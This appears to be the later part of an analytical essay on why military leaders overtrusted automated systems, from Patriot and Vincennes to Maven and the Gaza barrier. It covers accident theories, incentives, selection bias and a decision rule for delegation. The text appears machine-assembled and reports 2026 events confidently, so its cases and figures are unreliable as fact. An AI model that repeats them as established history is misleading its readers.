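| Oko, 1983 | Soviet commanders | First warning of an attack | Too few missiles; nothing on radar | Petrov, then radar crews | The same night; software later | Unknown |
| VRYAN, to 1991 | KGB leaders | No known decision | Nothing that could settle the matter | Nobody | About 10 years, when RYAN ended | Not applicable |
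| Sergeant York, 1982–85 | Army leaders | Nothing in combat | Poor results in trials | Krings's office | 3 years from the production order | Yes |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Rear Admiral Less, among others | Little, since people identified the aircraft | The ship's data tapes | Fogarty's investigators | Weeks for the facts | Displays: changes promised |
| Patriot's clock, 1991 | The project office | Tracking Scuds after long running | A 20% shift after 8 hours | Israel | 5 days to fix, 15 to deliver | Yes |
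| Patriot's Scud record, 1991 | President Bush, the Army | More automatic operation afterwards | Little proof of destroyed warheads | Congress, GAO, Postol and Lewis | 14 months for lower figures | Reliance on automatic mode continued |
| Patriot and aircraft, 2003 | Army leaders and crews | Classifying tracks, sometimes firing | Failures in tests; two shootdowns | Testers, then two review teams | A few years for the stated belief | Training still weak in 2017 |
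| Operational Net Assessment, 2002 | Joint Forces Command | Predicting an enemy's reactions | A surprise attack in an exercise; real wars | Van Riper, later Mattis | 6 years | Partly |
| Gaza barrier, 2021–23 | Political and army leaders | Guarding the border | Officers' warnings; the attack | Ortal and Vach, then Hamas | About 5 years | Unclear |
| Maven at Minab, 2026 | Some Central Command staff | Noticing outdated intelligence | A note from 2019; the strike | An analyst, then the Pentagon's inquiry | About half a year after the strike | Too early to tell |

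### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In the 1980s the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with two features. One is complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that these features call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central control because small problems spread quickly, while complexity requires people on the spot who understand the system and are free to act.

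A rival group of researchers thinks a good organisation can manage both. AIhub's *Robust Human Organizations* (2019) traces this "high-reliability" school to Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few errors. American aircraft carriers are the standard example. Such organisations study their own failures, defer to whoever knows most, and move authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires.

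The political scientist Scott Sagan set the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety*, his 1993 book on American nuclear forces. Purcell's review lists its main cases as the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule. In formerly classified archives, Sagan found a series of close calls that the high-reliability school had trouble explaining. One night in October 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, apparently a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sent pilots to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before take-off. Purcell writes that the bear nearly caused a nuclear strike on Cuba, but this is an exaggeration, because the fighters' job was to shoot down bombers.

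Perrow's theory explains the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 better than it explains any other case in the table. In Hawley's later account, units had put their launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown, and this measure, meant to prevent a repeat of the first accident, contributed to the second. The theory explains Dhahran poorly because Patriot's clock error was easy to predict.

The best evidence for the high-reliability school is the November 1979 case, when practised officers with their own sensor data saw within a minute that NORAD's screens were wrong. The Vincennes case is harder to reconcile with the school's recommendation to defer to experienced people. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on a false report because he trusted colleagues he knew to be reliable.

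A long safe record cannot settle the argument either. A system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of running for 30 years without one. Perrow's followers could attribute such a record to luck, and their opponents to good management. Both theories also deal with systems already in use, so they do little to explain why anyone thought those systems were ready.

### Users who come too late

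Ding's explanation starts earlier, with the contract for the software. In the American military's traditional process, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and users try it near the end, when changes are expensive. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that placed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in the first stage, when designers settle the basic concept. The engineer Matt Jaffe recalled that after his company sent the Navy its requirements for Aegis, the Navy met with the company once, for a few hours.

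Ding's clearest case is the collision near Singapore on 21 August 2017, when the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The ship had touch-screen steering, and in its backup mode crew members at different stations could take control, which left them confused about who was steering. The steering system's designers had not consulted the Navy's experts on human factors. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

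The McCain is also a case of too little trust. A design that is hard to understand can lead people to avoid automatic functions as easily as to rely on them too much. The ship's commander had grown used to the backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions, and that mode removed built-in safeguards.

For contrast, Ding describes Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that builds programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. Its planning tool scheduled 2,627 flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team repaired it within 12 hours. This is good evidence that such a team can repair software quickly, but weaker evidence about safety, because it comes from one 17-day operation in which a mistake was more likely to strand an aircraft than to shoot one down.

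Users in Israel had reported the fault before Dhahran, and an order to restart the computer regularly would have prevented the failure there. Ding attributes the failure to the distance between users and contractors, but he goes too far in writing that better Army organisation could not have prevented it. His theory also explains little about the Gaza border, where the lookouts who used the cameras gave warnings and their superiors dismissed them.

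### Rivalry and loss of control

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, expects armed forces to lose control of some of what they create. His report *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that complex, opaque and novel technologies will produce accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage. It also argues that rivals will soon have copies, often with weaker safeguards. Because deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents, Danzig wants rivals to agree on how to report and plan for accidents.

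Danzig sees little and declining benefit in keeping a person "in the loop". Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) gives the reasoning that a person who gets all their information from the machine cannot check it independently. Minab and the Patriot shootdowns support his view, but the NORAD alarms do not, because officers at other command posts had data that bypassed the faulty computer. Danzig's reasoning is sound, but it supports the narrower conclusion that a person is a useful check when they have another source of information and time to look at it.

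His other explanation is rivalry. He points to 1914, when each great power feared that its enemies would mobilise first. Germany's plans were so intricate that when the Kaiser asked to fight Russia alone, his generals told him it was impossible. Fear of a rival may also help explain why the Soviet Union put Oko on duty when so many of its satellites had failed early, and why the Pentagon now wants new AI models within 30 days of release. It explains McNamara's deadline poorly, because he wanted an alternative to a failing bombing campaign and North Vietnam had no sensor network for him to fear. It also fits Israel poorly, since its leaders trusted their barrier because they thought they were ahead.

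Writers on AI disagree about whether there is an arms race. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was then nowhere near large enough to count as one. But an article in Foreign Affairs (2019) had already argued that the danger was the perception of a race, which could lead countries to deploy unsafe systems even if no race existed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of using talk of an arms race to discard safety thresholds from the nuclear age.

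Judging by Lushenko's survey, the perception does not seem to make officers more trusting. It could still make leaders hurry to buy systems they distrust, but the survey did not measure that.

### Counting what the system produces

The Air Force counted trucks, and the Army counted interceptions. Such measures come from the people who run the system and rise with its activity, whether or not it achieves anything. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) explains why few people inside an organisation correct these figures. A programme that loses its funding never gets the chance to prove itself, so its manager has good reason to keep quiet about problems, a practice researchers call strategic misrepresentation.

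The manager may also be sincere. Lin cites research on motivated reasoning, in which people ask "Can I believe this?" of welcome news and "Must I believe this?" of unwelcome news. Outsiders cannot reliably tell a sincere optimist from an insincere one, and both may send headquarters the same report.

Incentives explain the gap between the figures given by a system's owners and those given by outsiders better than any of the accident theories. They explain the nuclear false alarms least well, because nobody at NORAD gained from false missile warnings. RYAN encouraged alarming reports, which shows that the incentive is not always to report success.

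Military culture can have a similar effect. RAND found that managers of the Army's Future Combat System thought they had to stay positive to motivate their staff. The Army spent at least $19 billion on the programme before it was cancelled. A planned shield against Soviet missiles never produced a deployed weapon, though Caspar Weinberger had written in 1983 that its goal was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions to any problems" that arose.

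Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York gun in 1985, so he cannot have been simply a credulous man. He had Krings's test results on the gun by then, whereas in 1983 there was no missile shield to test. The politics also differed, because the shield was President Reagan's own project.

### A commander who sees everything

Reynolds finds the same ambition in every generation of command systems, from Westmoreland's "battlefield panorama" onwards. Admiral William Owens wanted new technology in the 1990s to "lift the fog of war". In its 2022 strategy for Joint All Domain Command and Control, a plan to link sensors and commanders across all the services, the Pentagon promises to "sense", "make sense" and "act".

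The ambition explains the overestimates of Operational Net Assessment well. It also helps explain why visitors admired Igloo White's computer centre, and perhaps why staff thought Maven had compared every record on their map. It explains less about Patriot or the Sergeant York, whose buyers mainly wanted to shoot faster.

A constant ambition also cannot explain why beliefs change. Westmoreland went from sceptic to enthusiast within three years, in the same army with the same culture. Sensors had helped to defend Khe Sanh in the meantime, which may have persuaded him.

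### Success at a neighbouring task

Khe Sanh suggests an explanation that covers more of the cases than any of the theories do. People saw a system do one task well and trusted it with another that looked similar. General Keegan feared that the sensors' success at Khe Sanh would have this effect. The Army trusted Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds and then used it among friendly aircraft. Israel's leaders extended their confidence in the underground wall to the fence. The Sergeant York's designers relied on a fighter jet's radar to search among trees.

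Lin's explanation is that busy people habitually save effort by judging a new system from memories of an earlier success, without asking what has changed. This explanation has limits, because VRYAN had no successes to build on and Patriot's record against Scuds was doubtful.

It also leaves open why leaders trust too much at some times and not others. Scarcity may be part of the answer. Kuo (2021) argues in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* that an armed service gambles on a new capability when its commitments grow faster than its resources, and that it cuts old capabilities to free resources for the new one before it knows whether the new one works. His main example is the British army, which built brigades almost entirely of tanks before the Second World War and fared badly with them in the North African desert. The Germans did better by combining tanks with infantry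 and artillery.

Israel in 2023 resembles the British army Kuo describes, because its troops were in demand elsewhere and a new barrier seemed to make it safe to post few guards. Igloo White does not fit his theory, because the United States added the sensors to a huge air campaign and gave up little to get them.

### What corrected the mistakes

Corrections came fastest when somebody could check a physical fact, such as whether missiles were in the air or how high an airliner was flying. Beliefs about what an enemy would do took years to correct or were never tested.

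Outsiders supplied much of the contrary evidence, but few of them could force a change. The Army kept using Patriot's automatic mode despite the critics, and Joint Forces Command promoted its method for years after Van Riper's attack. The Sergeant York is the exception in the table, because the Defense Secretary acted on the independent test results.

Insiders often knew that the systems were overrated. The sensors, Patriot's automatic mode and the Gaza barrier all had critics inside the armed forces, and Hawley says his arguments for caution about Patriot "got nowhere". In two cases, Vietnam in 1972 and Israel in 2023, enemy attacks provided the decisive correction.

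Repairing a component is much easier than changing a belief. Engineers replaced a chip at NORAD and a few lines of code in Patriot. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) similarly finds that across air defence, experts acknowledged the problems of supervising automation and operators changed some of their tactics, but nobody seriously reconsidered whether to keep adding automatic functions. Bode and Watts support a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and the four systems they examine closely had all been involved in shootdowns, so they were likely to find problems. The Patriot record still supports their finding, since the Army improved the controls far more than the training.

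Sometimes a repair is enough. The officers who rejected NORAD's alarms did not overrate its computers, so a better error check and a stricter alert rule fixed most of the problem. At Dhahran, too, the mistaken belief was a small one, about how long crews left the Patriot system running.

Even a change of belief may not last. Fourteen years after Mattis's memorandum, the 2022 strategy called for technology to "perceive, understand, and predict the actions and intentions of adversaries". Software improved greatly in those years, and a new attempt may well do better, but an adversary who learns what the software predicts can still do something else.

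### Cases chosen because they failed

Nearly every case in the table is famous because something went wrong, so the table cannot show how often leaders overrate their systems. Defense One (2015) reported that at least 30 countries had deployed defensive systems with automatic modes that people supervise. Bode and Watts put the number of armed forces using some kind of automated air defence at 89 or more. Most of those systems have never been the subject of an inquiry. Some have worked well, and others have hardly ever faced an attack.

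Scholars of military innovation have made the opposite mistake. Kuo points out that they mostly study changes that made armies stronger. Stephen Rosen, who wrote one of the field's best-known books, reported that an extensive search turned up "no clear-cut cases of bad innovation" in the American military. The choice of cases would lead a reader of that literature to conclude that new systems nearly always help, and a reader of accident reports to conclude that they nearly always disappoint.

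The same problem affects the many inquiries that report ignored warnings. Suppose 20 out of 100 programmes fail badly, and somebody had warned in writing about 18 of those 20 and about 40 of the 80 that succeeded. An investigator who studies only the failures will find that leaders ignored a warning in 90% of them. Leaders at the time would have seen 58 warnings, of which only 31% were right. These numbers are invented. Nobody has counted the real ones, so it is unfair to treat every ignored warning as proof of negligence.

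Failures can still refute a general claim. A single Patriot shootdown with a person at the controls shows that human approval does not always prevent a mistake. Comparisons within one system are also fairly safe from this objection, because they include its successes. The barrier's record includes both its success against tunnels and its failure against bulldozers, so the explanation from neighbouring tasks deserves more weight than one based only on disasters.

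### Systems that earned their trust

Iron Dome has probably earned most of the confidence Israelis have in it. It has a narrow task, destroying short-range rockets heading for populated places, and has done this many times since 2011. Its misses are easy to notice because the rockets land in towns. The claim that it stops about 90% of the rockets it engages comes from the Israeli army, which owns it, so the exact figure deserves the same caution as Patriot's. Nobody could tell from years of good results how it would cope with 1,400 rockets and shells in half an hour.

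Automatic ship defence also has a good reputation. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis and Patriot have been widely viewed as successful since the late 1980s, despite their disasters. A missile flying straight at a ship leaves the crew little time to decide, and few harmless objects move that way. But attacks on ships are much rarer than rocket attacks from Gaza, so trust in these defences rests more on tests and on the simplicity of the task. It would be a mistake to extend that trust to deciding whether a distant aircraft is an airliner.

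Lin lists several AI systems as successes, including one that detects missile launches in satellite data and one that predicts part failures in more than 3,000 Air Force aircraft. The sources for these two are the company that built the first and a cloud provider's blog. Both systems may be excellent, but this evidence is no better than a contractor's brochure for one of the failed systems.

### The cost of waiting

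GPS had many doubters in the 1970s, including the GAO, which criticised the programme in 1977 because its users had not formally established that they needed it. When the 1991 Gulf War began, a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms and was hard to use. Today nearly every American vehicle and weapon that moves depends on GPS, and according to Lin the military now worries about depending on it too much. The GAO was an independent outsider here as well, but cancelling GPS because of its doubts would have been a serious mistake.

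Distrust can also kill people directly, as the silenced radar alarm off Bahrain in 1987 suggests. A slow institution can do less visible harm by leaving its staff with old tools, as at the Army War College in 2025. Danzig has since turned to this problem, arguing in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the department's rigid structure leads it to give AI and cyber operations too little weight. This is consistent with his earlier view, because an organisation can be both slow to buy a technology and careless in supervising it.

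Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the Army War College, go much further, arguing that in a fast, intense war, human approval will itself make AI systems worse. They predict that people who cannot keep up will approve decisions in bundles, accept whatever the machine recommends or quietly change its settings, while everyone pretends that they are in control. One of the officers who used Lavender described this kind of backlog, with "another 36,000 waiting".

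They are probably right about how overloaded people behave, but their conclusion that people should leave the process holds only where the enemy sets the pace. A ballistic missile arrives in minutes whatever the defender does. The school at Minab and the unchecked names on Lavender's list would still have been there later. Commanders chose the pace in those cases and could have shortened the queue by approving fewer targets.

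How much evidence a leader should demand depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a system can do a task, *G* the gain from delegating to it if it can, and *L* the loss if it cannot. Delegation is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss from delegating wrongly would be nine times the gain from delegating rightly, the leader should be more than 90% sure before delegating. If the two are equal, better than even odds are enough. This is why weak evidence can justify ordering crews to board their bombers but not launching a missile. A leader who asks for near-certainty before every delegation will lose some lives by waiting.

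### What a fair sample would need

A fair study would select systems without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could list every automated sensing or analysis system that the American armed forces approved for use from, for example, 2010 to 2020, including those that drew little attention. They would record what each system's sponsors claimed at the time, by task and conditions, and compare those claims with its performance over a fixed period. Whoever judged the original claims should not know the outcome. The study would have to count underestimates in the same way as overestimates, and also include useful systems that leaders rejected, which are the hardest to find because they have no record in service.

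The annual reports of the Pentagon's testing office would be a reasonable starting point, since they cover programmes that later succeeded as well as those that failed. But they contain test results rather than performance in war, and they leave out programmes the office does not oversee, which would often include planning software.

The sample would also need to be much larger than 13. If a random sample of 100 systems showed that leaders had overrated 20% of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. With 13 systems it would be about 22 points, even if they had been a random sample. The main obstacle would be that the records of what a system did in combat, and of what its commanders expected of it, are mostly secret.
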